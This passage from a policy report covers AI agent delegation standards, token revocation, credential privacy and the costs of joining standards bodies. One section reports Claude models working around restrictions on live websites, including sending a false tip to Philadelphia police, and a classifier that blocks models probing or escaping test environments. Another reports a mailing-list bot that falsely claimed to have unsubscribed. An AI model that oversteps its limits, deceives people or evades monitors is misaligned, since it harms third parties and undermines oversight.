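Suppose each token lasts 60 minutes and authority passes through three agents. The first agent gets its token at minute 0 and exchanges it just before minute 60, which gives the second agent a token that lasts until almost minute 120. If the second agent also waits until just before its token expires, the third agent's token lasts until almost minute 180. If the user revoked her permission just after minute 0 and no server was notified, the agents could keep acting for about 180 minutes. If no token may expire later than the one exchanged for it, all three tokens expire by minute 60. In general, authority passed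 through n agents with tokens of length T can last for almost nT without that rule and for T with it.

The table shows what happens if the user revokes at minute 10.

| Arrangement | Last token expires | Authority left after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Each step can get a new 60-minute token and no server learns of the revocation | About minute 180 | About 170 minutes |
| One server handles every exchange and stops at minute 10 | Minute 70 at the latest | Up to 60 minutes |
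| No child token outlives its parent | Minute 60 | 50 minutes |
| Services ask the issuer about every request | Any time | None after the next check |

The 180-minute figure depends on a limit of three steps. If nobody limits the number of exchanges, agents can extend authority indefinitely by passing it on. This can happen without malice, since a purchasing agent that runs for days may exchange tokens as part of its normal work.

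Jones and colleagues allow a new token to outlive the one it was exchanged for. They write that an exchange does not create a tight link between the two tokens, and that passing on a revocation is not a general property of the protocol. In one of their examples, a program exchanges a token with about ten minutes left for one that lasts an hour, so the new token outlives the old one by about 50 minutes. The authorisation server decides how long the new token lasts and can choose a much shorter lifetime, as in another example where the token lasts one minute.

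In the WIMSE text, Kasselman and colleagues write that credentials SHOULD be short-lived, but they give no maximum lifetime and do not require a child token to expire by the time its parent does. One sentence would add that rule. Developers of long-running agents could reasonably object, because their agents would have to request renewals from further up the chain, perhaps while the user was asleep. Jones and colleagues explicitly allow renewable tokens for jobs that continue when the user is absent. A group could answer the objection by allowing longer lifetimes only when services also check for revocation.

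Services can check whether a token is still valid in several ways. In token introspection, the service asks the issuer whether the token is active, which makes revocation almost immediate but adds a request each time. An issuer can also publish a list of token statuses for services to consult, and Kühlewind and Birkholz plan to reuse OAuth's format for this. With the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, the issuer sends a message when a user withdraws access or a risk level changes. Under the WIMSE text, a service MAY subscribe to such messages. If it does, it MUST act on them "without undue delay" and stop using tokens that are no longer valid. This requirement therefore applies only to services that choose to subscribe, and the text does not define "undue".

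South calls revocation "largely unsolved", particularly for tokens that agents have narrowed offline, because there may be no clear way to send a revocation down the chain. The whitepaper also distinguishes revoking an agent's current access from removing its identity. If an attacker has taken over an agent, the agent's registration and trust relationships can outlast the revoked token and give the attacker a way back in.

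Because revocation may arrive late, South recommends limiting the number of operations as well as the time. If hotels check only that each charge is under $300, ten charges before the token expires could cost the user nearly $3,000. A token that allows only one payment of up to $300 would limit the total to $300, whether it lasts one hour or three. Like the spending limit, a limit on operations requires someone to keep a shared count.

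### What safety researchers proposed

AI safety researchers had asked for some of these mechanisms before the drafts appeared. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed an identifier for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. People dealing with the system could use the identifier to look up safety certifications or find whom to contact if the system needed to be shut down. The WIMSE text now requires an identifier for every agent, and credentials MAY contain extra attributes. But it has no field for safety certifications or a shutdown contact, and it does not specify whether each session counts as a separate agent.

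*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) went further and called for shared systems to attribute agents' actions, shape their interactions, and detect and remedy harm. AUDIT would cover much of the attribution. One remedy the paper discussed, a way to undo an agent's actions, is not in the WIMSE text. In that text, "remediation" means ending sessions, discarding tokens or reducing privileges, none of which reverses a completed action such as a hotel charge.

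*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposed adding agent-specific credentials to OAuth and OpenID Connect, so that a service could verify the user, the agent and the delegation between them. It also proposed translating plain-language instructions into access rules that software can enforce. Both ideas reappear in the OpenID whitepaper, which South edited. The WIMSE text identifies the user and the agent with ordinary OAuth fields and omits the translation of instructions into access rules.

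The WIMSE text has six authors. One of them, Jeff Lombardo, also co-wrote the whitepaper, which thanks two of the other five, Aaron Parecki and Nick Steele, for direct contributions. Ideas from safety research could plausibly enter a draft through this overlap, but the overlap does not prove influence, because identity engineers had standardised the `act` field years earlier. The parts most specific to AI safety, such as certifications, shutdown contacts and ways to undo harm, have made the least progress.

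### A false tip on a public web form

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. *Fortune* and *The Business Times* reported that the tip was treated as spam and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

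Better tracing would probably have helped most. Web Bot Auth, the IETF method for bots to identify themselves to websites, could have shown the police that the tip came from Anthropic's systems, and they could have contacted the company the same day. This would have required the agent to sign its requests and the police website to check the signatures. Anthropic was eventually able to identify the model and the tip, so it evidently had some records, but better audit formats would not have guaranteed that someone looked at them.

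Limits on delegated authority would have done little at the website itself, because a tip line accepts messages from the public and there was no token to narrow. Sweeney (2026) asked the AUDIT proponents for a format for evidence of an agent's actions that would work on shopping sites that do not use OAuth. South makes the broader point that agents bypass the authorisation controls built for software when they operate a web browser as a person would. In Philadelphia, the effective limit would have been for Anthropic to block the agent's access to outside websites. After the incidents, the company suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

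Revoking the agent's authority could have prevented further tips, but it could not have recalled the first one. Someone would have had to notice that tip first and then cut off the agent's internet access, because the form required no credential.

The case supports a common objection to this line of work, that identity does not establish intent or good behaviour. A fully identified agent with valid authority can still send a false tip, misunderstand an instruction or follow an attacker's hidden commands. Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that their architecture does not address the alignment of the model behind the agent. South likewise writes that an ordinary software identity confirms what a program is, but that an agent's behaviour matters too.

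Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a control on model behaviour that the company built after earlier incidents. A classifier monitors for a model aggressively probing or trying to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This could stop a harmful action even on a website with no access controls, provided that the classifier detects the action. It protects only systems whose operator has chosen to run it.

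The standards are still useful, even though the objection is right about what identity can prove, because someone who detects bad behaviour needs a way to act on it across several companies. If the hotel agent starts making strange bookings, the travel company can send a warning through the Shared Signals Framework. Hotels that subscribe can then stop accepting the agent's tokens before they expire, but other hotels will go on accepting them.

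## Privacy objections to digital credentials and agent identifiers

Hotels can act on a travel company's warning about a misbehaving agent only if they recognise the agent when it next makes a booking. An identifier that makes this possible could also let them recognise an ordinary customer everywhere she stays. Privacy specialists have argued for years about this problem with digital identity cards, and some engineers now want agents to carry the same kind of credential.

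### How a credential travels

An issuer, such as a government, signs a set of claims about a person and sends them to her wallet, usually an app on her phone. When a shop or website (the verifier) asks her to prove something, the wallet shows her the request. If she agrees, the wallet sends the relevant claims with evidence that the issuer signed them, and the verifier checks that evidence against the issuer's public key. The W3C Security Interest Group's *Threat Model for Decentralized Credentials* (2026) points out that this check shows that a credential is authentic but not that its contents are true. If the issuer has the wrong date of birth, its signature on that date will still be valid.

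Each of these parties can learn too much. A verifier can ask for more data than it needs and keep what it gets. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Digital identity wallets* (2025) describes this risk as greater with a wallet than with paper documents, because people can hand over data without noticing. An issuer can learn where people use their credentials if verifiers contact it. Services that let people sign in to many sites with one account already have this problem, because the company behind the account can see which sites they visit. A wallet avoids it by keeping the credential on the phone, unless verifiers still ask the issuer whether the credential is valid. The wallet software may also leak data or collect more than it should.

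### Why hiding fields does not stop tracking

Selective disclosure means showing some of the claims in a credential and hiding the rest. For example, a wine shop needs to know that a customer is over 18, but not her date of birth. Unlinkability means that nobody can link two uses of a credential to the same person. EDPS distinguishes several parties who might make that link: verifiers, the issuer, whoever keeps the revocation records, and an issuer and verifier working together.

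A credential can offer selective disclosure without unlinkability. In a common design, the issuer combines each attribute aᵢ with a random number rᵢ and hashes the result. It then signs all the hashes together with the public key of the person's phone:

hᵢ = H(rᵢ, aᵢ)

σ = Sign(issuer's secret key; h₁, …, hₙ, phone's public key)

When a user proves her age, her wallet sends the "over 18" claim, its random number, the list of hashes, the phone's public key and the signature σ. The verifier recomputes the claim's hash, finds it in the list and checks σ. It cannot work out her name from the other hashes because it does not have their random numbers.

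Suppose she proves her age to a wine shop, which has her name and address for deliveries, and to an online forum for people with gambling debts, where she uses a false name. Both receive the same signature σ, the same hashes and the same key. If the shop and the forum compare records, they can attach her name and address to everything she has written on the forum. The issuer could identify her from the forum's records alone, because it knows whose credential has that signature.

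The EDPS describes this weakness in the ISO/IEC standards that the EU chose for its identity wallet. The cryptographer Søren Eller Thomsen had raised it in *A Cryptographer's Feedback on the European Digital Identity Framework* when the European Commission consulted on the rules.

### Single-use batches and zero-knowledge proofs

A wallet can avoid repeating a signature by using each credential only once. The issuer sends a batch of, say, 30 credentials with the same claims but different random numbers, keys and signatures, and the wallet discards each one after use. The wine shop and the forum then have nothing to match. Bormann and Lehmann (2026) object in *Enabling Anonymous Credentials for Digital Identity Wallets* that issuers have to manage all the batches and wallets all the keys. An issuer that keeps a list of the signatures can still recognise every one.

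Agents would add to the burden because they could use credentials much faster than people do. Someone who proves her age twice a day uses 30 credentials in about two weeks. An agent comparing prices at 200 hotels would need 200 credentials within minutes if every hotel asked for one.

With the BBS signature scheme, the wallet sends a zero-knowledge proof instead of the issuer's signature. The proof shows the verifier that the wallet holds a validly signed credential containing "over 18" and reveals nothing else. The wallet makes a new randomised proof each time, so even the issuer cannot match a proof to a particular credential.

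| Design | Can two verifiers link her visits? | Can the issuer and a verifier link them together? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reusable credential with hashed fields | Yes | Yes | Little extra work |
| Batch of single-use credentials | No, if the wallet never reuses one | Yes | Many credentials and keys to manage |
| Zero-knowledge proof, such as BBS | No | No | New standards and limited hardware support |

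None of these designs helps if she discloses her name, or a combination of claims that few other people share.

Cryptographers have had practical zero-knowledge credentials for about 25 years, but few products use them. One obstacle is that phone security chips support only an older signature method, ECDSA, and wallets rely on those chips to stop people copying credentials to other devices. Bormann and Lehmann give rough estimates of speed and proof size. The simplest BBS version takes about 10 milliseconds and produces a 1-kilobyte proof, but it needs a device signature other than ECDSA. Versions that work with ECDSA take about 400 milliseconds and produce proofs of 1.5 to 300 kilobytes. A person at a till would hardly notice that delay, but an agent contacting 200 hotels one after another would spend 80 seconds on proofs. A future quantum computer might also let people forge these proofs,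 although it would not expose those who had used them.

### Phoning home, over-asking and exclusion

The ISO/IEC standard for mobile driving licences includes an option called server retrieval, in which the verifier uses a token from the phone to fetch the holder's data from the issuer. The issuer then knows where the licence is being used. Concern about this at an identity workshop led to a public statement called "No Phone Home", according to Biometric Update's *‘mDL don’t phone home’*. More than 80 organisations and experts had signed it by its release on 2 June 2025. They included cryptographers, state legislators and heads of digital identity companies, as ACLU's *Digital Identity Leaders and Privacy Experts Sound the Alarm* (2025) reported, and StateScoop also listed EFF and CDT. The signatories argued that if a system has this capability, even switched off, someone will eventually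 use it. The ACLU added that a government which sees every use could also block people from using their IDs.

Some identity engineers were impatient with the campaign. On W3C's credentials mailing list, Andrew Hughes asked what the critics would complain about next if the standard dropped server retrieval. Alkhraishi (2025) called his message needlessly aggressive. Alan Karp shared the critics' concern but wondered whether contacting an issuer might have legitimate uses, in an exchange that Stoecker (2025) continued.

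The campaign still got results. AAMVA, the association of North American motor vehicle agencies, prohibited server retrieval. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Nearly 100 Experts Are Saying "No Phone Home"* welcomed this step but asked for such capabilities to be removed completely. According to Biometric Update's *Nein telefon heim*, the German government said that its wallet would communicate directly with verifiers, without involving the issuer. These are promises about how authorities will use the standard, so they only partly answer the objection to having such capabilities in it, even unused.

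A second criticism is that websites will ask for identity more often once people can show it easily. Appelquist and Thomson (2025) made this argument in *Preventing Abuse of Digital Credentials*, written for W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which reviews new web features. They cite Aadhaar, India's identity scheme, which covers roughly a billion people. Aadhaar was legally optional, but businesses often refused to deal with people who did not use it. India's Supreme Court struck down the provision allowing non-government use in 2018, but in 2025 the government opened the scheme to any entity.

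Better cryptography does little about this because, as EFF points out, a zero-knowledge proof does not stop a site from asking for too much information, asking repeatedly or recording a visitor's IP address. The age-verification industry's association, AVPA, replies that the problem is poor implementation, which audits against international standards can catch. An audit can show that a site handles a proof correctly, but EFF also questions whether the site should demand one at all. EU law addresses that question by requiring verifiers to register what they intend to request. At the end of 2025, however, verifiers did not have to show their registration to the wallet during a transaction unless a member state required it, so a wallet might be unable to identify requests it should refuse.

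People without acceptable documents may lose access altogether. Appelquist and Thomson give the example of refugees, who may be unable or afraid to use credentials from their home country. They suggest that sites that don't need to know who the issuer is could accept credentials from bodies such as the UN refugee agency. They also suggest making valid credentials fail some of the time, so that every site has to maintain another way in. They acknowledge that this alternative may be much less private.

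In December 2025 the Technical Architecture Group finished reviewing the Digital Credentials API, the browser feature that websites would use to request credentials, with the verdict "satisfied with concerns". Writing for the group, lolaodelola (2025) said that changes to the specification had dealt with some technical objections but that the risk of overuse remained.

### The dispute over the EU wallet

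EU law requires member states to offer citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet must support techniques that ensure unlinkability where a person doesn't need to identify herself. Lehmann thinks the batch design doesn't meet this requirement, because it can't prevent an issuer and a verifier from linking someone's activity. A later slide by Bormann and Lehmann compares the law to an order to fly to the moon, and the technical framework to a rule that everyone must go by car.

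The Commission reportedly held back because phones could not support the new methods well, the technology was immature and standards were missing. The EDPS acknowledged these problems but recommended full privacy protection from the start, even if that delayed the wallet. Failing that, it wanted a design that would make zero-knowledge proofs easy to add later.

The Commission seems to have taken the second course. By 2026 it was considering two zero-knowledge methods for a second version of the wallet, according to Bormann and Lehmann, and the European standards body ETSI was working on both. Biometric Update's *Conformance framework for EU Digital Identity Wallets arrives with ARF v3.0* described version 3.0 of the framework as mainly concerned with testing and certification before the December deadline. The first wallets will therefore probably rely on batches at best. The cryptographers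 influenced the plans for version two, but by the time it arrives, issuers and verifiers across Europe will have built their systems around version one.

### What an agent's activity reveals

The W3C threat model assumes that the person described by a credential uses it herself, through a browser. An agent that presents its user's credential doesn't fit this standard wallet case. Under the model, designers should add further roles if the user can delegate the credential.

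In an account of the November IETF meeting in San Francisco, Flanagan argues that an agent's requests can reveal what a person was trying to do, under what constraints, and which decisions she was willing to hand over. A list of the websites she had visited would reveal much less. Flanagan also distinguishes between the purposes of identifying an agent, such as settling liability or keeping out malicious traffic, and notes that some may not require identification. Sellers also have a commercial reason to identify agents, since an agent that buys exactly what its user wants bypasses advertisements and offers to upgrade. A request for identity that a company presents as a safety measure may therefore also serve its marketing.

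The WIMSE draft gives every agent exactly one identifier. The fewer people an agent serves, the more its identifier reveals about each of them. If a travel company's agent makes bookings for 100,000 customers, its identifier reveals little about any one of them. But a personal agent's identifier points to its only user as surely as a phone number does, even when nobody has recorded the user's name.

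Kühlewind and Birkholz deal with this risk in the privacy section of their AUDIT draft. Services could use the shared trace identifier, which connects their records for an auditor, to follow the user. When a request crosses from one organisation to another, the accompanying audit data can also reveal roughly how large the task is, how its steps fit together and who took part earlier. Even a log that stores only hashes shows that something happened at a certain time. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest several protections:

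- a different identifier for each service;
- encryption that lets only a chosen auditor read the chain identifier;
- an opaque identifier at an organisation's boundary, with the key to its meaning kept inside;
- storage of prompts and responses outside the public log.

Only the last of these is a firm requirement, and it applies to specifications that nobody has written yet. The draft says that the others "can" or "could" help. Its sample access token gives the calendar service the user's identifier and the agent's in plain text. The samples are placeholders, but developers often copy them, so a privacy group could ask for a sample token that uses a separate identifier for each service.

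Other proposals record even more. In the MCPI demonstration described in W3C CCG's *CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026), an agent searched a shop for a hammer. The search needed no permission, but the system still attached a signed proof traceable to the agent. The developers want such a signature on every tool call, as an unalterable record of who did what and when. That record might settle a dispute over a purchase, but it would also permanently include searches for things the user only considered buying.

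### Tracing against privacy

Chan, Kolt and colleagues wanted identifiers for AI systems so that people could investigate incidents and find whoever was responsible. They were concerned about harmful systems, while the "No Phone Home" signatories worried mainly about governments tracking citizens. According to the *Minutes for IETF 125 AI Agent Security Side Meeting*, participants at the March meeting agreed both that agents need individual identities "and thus visibility" and that agent identity needs more work on privacy.

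The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police shows how far identifying agents is compatible with protecting privacy. A signature identifying Anthropic would have been enough for the police, and it would have exposed no member of the public because the agent was not acting for one. But if a frightened witness sent a real tip through an agent, the agent company's logs could lead back to her. The signature would be the same in both cases, so her safety would depend on what records the company keeps and who can demand them.

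The aims conflict more directly over revocation. An agent loses its authority fastest if each service checks with the issuer on every request, but "No Phone Home" opposes that kind of contact for identity cards. If services instead download a list covering thousands of tokens, the issuer does not learn which token they are checking. If they download it every ten minutes, a revoked agent could keep acting for up to ten minutes. That delay seems acceptable for a hotel booking but less so for a large bank transfer.

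The privacy gain may be small, however, if the issuer knows which services the agent uses. Under OAuth token exchange, an agent often names the service it is trying to reach, so the authorisation server can compile a list of these services. The wallet designers tried to avoid this arrangement, but the agent drafts largely bring it back.

Detecting harm early is harder to reconcile with privacy. Suppose an agent makes one suspicious booking at each of 50 hotels. No single hotel would see a pattern, so finding it would require linking the bookings before anyone has proved wrongdoing. A safety researcher would want some party to be able to do this, but a privacy advocate would expect that party to track innocent customers too, or a government to demand the results.

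### Designs that ease the conflict

A wallet or agent can use a different pseudonym for each service. It might keep a secret k and compute

pseudonym = H(k, name of service)

so that a hotel recognises a returning agent but cannot match it to the one an airline sees. EDPS describes a similar method for wallets. The cost is that a hotel's warning about a pseudonym means nothing to other hotels, and the suspicious agent in the example would look like 50 unrelated customers. The protection also ends when the traveller gives her name and card details, so it covers searches better than stays.

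Another approach is to keep activity pseudonymous and identify the person only after an incident. EDPS recommends that fraud investigators link suspicious transactions without names and identify someone only if the investigation requires it. The opaque identifiers in the AUDIT draft could work the same way, with the agent's operator holding the key needed to interpret them. Investigators would then depend on the operator, which might lose the records, refuse to cooperate or respond slowly. Users would have to trust the operator to resist improper demands. The design also retains a tracing capability, which the "No Phone Home" signatories warned against. Splitting the key between two independent bodies would make abuse harder but would also slow urgent investigations.

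With a zero-knowledge credential, an agent could prove that somebody had authorised a hotel room costing up to $300 without revealing who. The hotel would learn nothing else, and an investigator would learn nothing more from the credential if the agent later caused harm. Spending limits also become difficult to enforce. If two uses of the credential can't be linked, only a party that keeps count, such as the user's bank, can tell that the agent has spent the same $300 twice. Appelquist and Thomson add that people may find such credentials easier to share.

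Personhood credentials address the narrower problem of telling whether a real person is behind an account. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), which Appelquist and Thomson cite, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed that an issuer give each person only one credential, and that the holder use a separate pseudonym at each service. A website could then limit every person to, say, five agents without learning anyone's name. The paper's many co-authors include Flanagan, Tobin South and the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, so the groups that want traceability and privacy overlap. But a personhood credential would not show what an agent may do or who should answer for its mistakes, and the holder could sell or lend the credential to someone running thousands of agents. It would also exclude people whom no issuer will vouch for, and give websites one more document to ask for.

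## What participation costs and who pays for it

Most of the changes suggested so far, such as a rule that no token may outlive its parent, would take a sentence or two in a draft. But a specialist has to find the right draft, write the sentence and argue for it through months of email. The standards bodies charge little or nothing to take part, so the main cost is the specialist's time, which few organisations outside industry pay for.

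### Fees and dues

The table lists 2026 prices in US dollars from the IETF's fee notices, W3C's *Membership Fees* and the OpenID Foundation's current membership page.

| Body | Free of charge | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| IETF | Mailing lists, drafts, published standards | Each meeting: $270–390 remote, $950–1,300 on site |
| W3C | Community groups, comments on drafts | $7,900 a year for a US non-profit |
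| OpenID Foundation | Contributing to working groups and community groups | $50 a year for an individual, $250 for a non-profit |

The IETF holds three meetings a year, and the fee for each depends on when a person registers. For Vienna in July 2026, a week on site cost $950 before the agenda came out and $1,180 after that, and the IETF (2025) proposal set the price for the last two weeks at $1,300. Austrian VAT added another 20%. The IETF described these fees as the only possible monetary cost of taking part, but that leaves out travel and time.

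Anyone who cannot afford the IETF's remote fee can have it waived. *Meeting Registration Fee Waivers* sets no limit on the number of remote waivers, and staff neither ask for a reason nor check eligibility. Under an IETF policy on remote fees, people who use the free option must get the same functions as those who pay, and others must not be able to tell who used it. At the Vienna meeting, 397 people used a waiver, 59% of all remote participants, according to the IETF's slides for that week. In-person waivers are much scarcer. The IETF granted 14 of 26 requests, and IETF guidance says that these waivers cover only the fee, so recipients still pay for their flights and hotels.

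W3C's dues depend on an organisation's revenue, type and country. It has no membership for individuals, but a group's chair and the W3C staff contact can approve someone as an invited expert, who pays no dues. Under W3C's *Invited Expert Agreement* (2023), invited experts normally pay their own travel and other costs, and W3C limits how many it invites so that organisations still have a reason to join. The blogger Manton Reece (2026) quotes a rule that W3C does not normally invite employees of organisations with a significant business interest in its results. A civil-society specialist may therefore qualify more easily than an engineer from a small company.

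The agreement can also limit what campaigners share with colleagues and the public. Some W3C groups work in confidence, and W3C gives access to the individual expert, not the expert's organisation. An expert in such a group should generally discuss its proceedings only with people bound by the same rules, unless the role includes sharing selected information with outsiders. An advocate who wants to consult colleagues or organise public pressure should first check whether the group works in confidence.

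The OpenID Foundation charges far less than W3C to join. For $250 a year, a non-profit gets a vote on final specifications, which other contributors lack. Members can also stand and vote in elections for the community's representatives on the board, according to the Foundation's election notice. A company that pays $50,000 a year gets a board seat without an election. About a third of the Foundation's money comes from projects that members ask for and fund, according to *About OpenID*. A non-profit would therefore need far more than the membership fee to start a project of its own.

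### A year's budget for one specialist

Suppose a non-profit in Washington hires a full-time specialist for 2027 to follow two groups, WIMSE at the IETF and the OpenID Foundation's community group on AI identity. The salary is $125,000, near the middle of the ranges in two job advertisements, EFF's *Policy and Research Staff Technologist* ($108,457 to $143,300) and CDT's *Senior Technologist, AI Governance Lab* ($105,000 to $145,000).

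The specialist attends the year's three IETF meetings, in Kuala Lumpur, Berlin and Vancouver. The budget assumes:

- employer taxes and benefits equal to 25% of salary;
- the 2026 early registration fee for each meeting, without VAT;
- return flights of $1,500, $1,100 and $600;
- six nights at each meeting for $279 plus 17.7% tax, the San Francisco price in IETF's *127 Meeting Venue and Hotels*;
- $100 a day for meals and local transport, for seven days each time.

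The non-profit also joins W3C so that it can review the charter of any future working group on agents.

| Item | Three meetings in person | Remote only |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $125,000 | $125,000 |
| Employer taxes and benefits | $31,250 | $31,250 |
| IETF registration | $3,540 | $1,005 |
| Flights | $3,200 | – |
| Hotels | $5,911 | – |
| Meals and local transport | $2,100 | – |
| OpenID Foundation dues | $250 | $250 |
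| W3C dues | $7,900 | $7,900 |
| **Total** | **$179,151** | **$165,405** |

Staff costs make up 87% of the first total and 94% of the second. Registration and dues together make up less than 7% of the first, and most of that is the W3C membership, which the specialist does not need in order to follow either group. Even if every standards body abolished its fees, the non-profit would still need more than $167,000. The budget leaves out office costs, management and the dues of any industry consortium.

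The result depends on the specialist working full time. Regular participants in the IETF's latest community survey reported spending a median of six hours a week on IETF work (IETF, 2026). That is 15% of a 40-hour week, which would cost about $23,400 at the same salary. Fees and travel would cost almost as much, at $22,901. Cheaper meetings would therefore make a real difference for someone who follows standards alongside another job.

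They would also help organisations in lower-wage countries. If a specialist there cost $30,000 a year to employ, registration and travel for three meetings at the prices above would add about 50% to that cost.

### Taking part only online

Remote participation saves $13,746 a year, or about 8%, so a budget that covers twelve specialists who travel would cover roughly thirteen who participate remotely. Because the saving is small, the choice should depend mainly on how much influence a specialist loses by not attending in person.

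Some people contribute successfully without travelling. According to Digital Watch's *Networking Session #138 IAB Tech & Policy*, nearly 40% of published IETF standards have authors who never attended a meeting in person. This shows that a remote author can get a document finished, but it is weaker evidence that someone can do so alone, because many documents have several authors and a co-author may have attended.

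For many people, taking part remotely is a second choice. In the IETF's survey after its 118th meeting, in Prague, 60% of those who explained why they had stayed at home could not get funding to travel, and 42% could not take a week away. Only 29% preferred to take part remotely. Judging by the percentages, only about 45 people seem to have answered the question, but an IETF summary of several meeting surveys also found that a fairly steady proportion of remote participants would have liked to attend in person, and that most of them lacked the money.

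Remote participants miss the conversations in corridors and over dinner where people find co-authors and work out compromises. Agentproto grew out of a side meeting in Montreal. The IETF confirms decisions on its mailing lists, so people who missed a meeting can still object to what was decided there. But by then, several people may have agreed on a text and be reluctant to reopen it.

Remote participants may also have trouble being heard during a session. The IETF's draft minutes of the agentproto session in Vienna record many comments made in the online chat. The area director answered one about the framework. Thomas Hardjono asked in the chat whether the framework would cover the ownership of agents, so that people could establish legal liability, and the minutes record no reply. But many questions asked at the microphone have no recorded reply either, and people in the room could also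 use the chat, so the minutes don't show how much worse remote participants fared.

The time difference has a more obvious effect. The Vienna session began at 9 a.m., which was 3 a.m. in Washington. When the IETF meets in Kuala Lumpur next March, a 9-to-5 working day there will run from 8 p.m. to 4 a.m. in Washington. A remote specialist can watch a recording the next day but cannot contribute to the discussion.

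One trip a year may be the best use of a small travel budget. Attending the Vancouver meeting in person and the other two remotely would add about $4,100 to the budget for remote participation. The specialist could meet the chairs and main authors in Vancouver and then work with them by email.

### Trust, reading and jargon

Even a fully funded newcomer can spend a long time without much influence. In the Prague survey, 53% of the 335 people who answered a question about their experience had taken part in eleven or more meetings, which takes more than three years at three meetings a year. People who stay that long know who has made a promise before and which objections a group has already considered.

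*Strangers in a Strange Land* (Davidson, Morris and Courtney, 2002) describes how standards work looked to three people at CDT who had begun it two years earlier. They found that advocates may need weeks or months to learn the technical background before they can comment on a single issue. Engineers also judged a contribution partly by whether the contributor stayed to help find an answer. An advocate who sends one well-argued objection and leaves is therefore likely to get less attention than one who keeps coming back with new text.

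The reading alone is a large job. In 2025 people sent 143,903 messages to IETF mailing lists, almost 400 a day, and submitted 3,274 different Internet-Drafts. The IETF also held 258 online-only meetings between its three main meetings. A specialist following two groups needs only a small part of this, but work on agents keeps appearing in new places, as the list of groups related to agentproto shows.

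The community survey supports this complaint, although its sample is weak. The organisers sent it to about 50,000 addresses in December 2025, and the IETF reports both 1,480 and more than 1,700 respondents, either of which is a response rate of about 3%. The most common obstacle in every category of respondent was the time needed to read email and documents. New participants rated that time at 2.69 and the complexity of the process at 2.94, scores the IETF counts as very poor. They were also slightly more likely to advise others against taking part than to recommend it, while regular participants were strongly positive. Some of that gap may exist because people who dislike the IETF leave before becoming regulars.

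Jargon slows the reading. To follow the Vienna discussion of sessions, a listener had to know how SIP, WebRTC, QUIC and MoQ differ, because speakers used these protocols as shorthand for design choices. An AI safety researcher may understand language models better than anyone in the room and still miss the point of an exchange. Learning the necessary vocabulary takes time, which is one reason a specialist should follow two groups rather than ten.

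On a panel reported in Digital Watch's *Enhancing CSO participation in global digital policy processes* (2024), Karolina Iwańska of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law said that civil-society groups lack time, money and technical knowledge, and that long processes need constant funding. She also said that some groups doubt whether their contributions matter, so they may be reluctant to spend scarce staff time on them.

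Some engineers think such accounts exaggerate. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #34 How Do Technical Standards Shape Connectivity and Inclusion* (2025) reports that Harold, a technologist in the audience at a 2025 panel, complained that none of the speakers worked on technical standards. He rejected the ideas that engineers do not care about rights and that civil society does not understand technology. Colin Perkins of the University of Glasgow, who has long taken part in the IETF, objected to criticism that treats all standards bodies as alike. Perkins has a point about money, since complaints about membership fees are fair to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, but do not apply to the IETF, although open membership does not reduce the amount participants have to read.

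### Conduct, time zones and visas

Bad behaviour also puts people off. The 2025 community survey was the first to include an open question, and 241 people answered it. Bad behaviour and weak moderation were one of the five main themes, and regular participants were especially concerned about them. Yet regular participants also rated their ability to share their views in working groups at 4.55 out of 5, so the problem may come from a few people or a few lists. In July 2026 the IETF's leadership appointed a team of six moderators, but it is too early to say whether they have made a difference. The IETF also has an ombudsteam that handles harassment complaints in confidence.

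Regular calls pose the same time-zone problem as the big meetings. The OpenID Foundation's group on AI identity usually meets at 9 a.m. Pacific time, which is early evening in London but 1 or 2 a.m. in Tokyo. It holds some calls at 4 p.m. Pacific, which suits Tokyo but is midnight in London. The W3C credentials group restarted a monthly call for the Asia-Pacific region in April 2026. People there can join it at a reasonable hour, but their discussion may be separate from the one on the main weekly call.

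Fewer survey respondents mention visas, probably because the surveys miss many of the people affected. Only 4% of the remote participants who responded after the Prague meeting mentioned a visa, which would be two people. Someone who expects a visa refusal may never register or see the questionnaire. The IETF spreads the burden by moving its meetings between continents, because San Francisco and Shenzhen are hard to reach for different people.

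### AI tools on both sides

AI tools can reduce some of this work. Orie Steele, a co-chair of the agentproto session, used Anthropic's Claude Code to draft the minutes from the notes, chat transcript and slides. Anyone who missed the two-hour session could then read what dozens of people had argued. The chairs were still responsible for correcting the draft. A specialist could use a similar tool to find the twenty messages a week that concern revocation, as long as they read those messages themselves before replying.

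The same tools can also add to the reading. In April 2026 the chairs of the W3C credentials group reported that a bot had been answering many messages on the mailing list, despite the group's ban on bots. One participant, Joe Andrieu, asked the bot to unsubscribe. It falsely replied that it had, and the chairs needed help from W3C staff to remove it. The chairs reminded members that everything on the list must be a person's own writing.

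The chairs were less sure about people who use AI to improve their own messages. This helps those who struggle to write in English, and could remove a barrier to participation that travel grants don't address. But it also produces long messages that everyone else has to read. The group had no firm rule on this, and W3C was drafting its own policy.

Safety researchers should be careful with their first few messages to a standards group, because these strongly influence whether engineers take later ones seriously. A group that has just removed a bot will be suspicious of fluent, wordy comments from someone it doesn't know.

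### Who pays now

Employers pay for most participation. After its Montreal meeting in November 2025, the IETF asked attendees for their main source of funding, and 233 people answered:

| Main source of funding | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 158 | 68% |
| Fee waiver | 23 | 10% |
| Personal funds | 14 | 6% |
| Grant or bursary | 14 | 6% |
| Own business | 11 | 5% |
| Clients | 8 | 3% |
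| Other | 5 | 2% |

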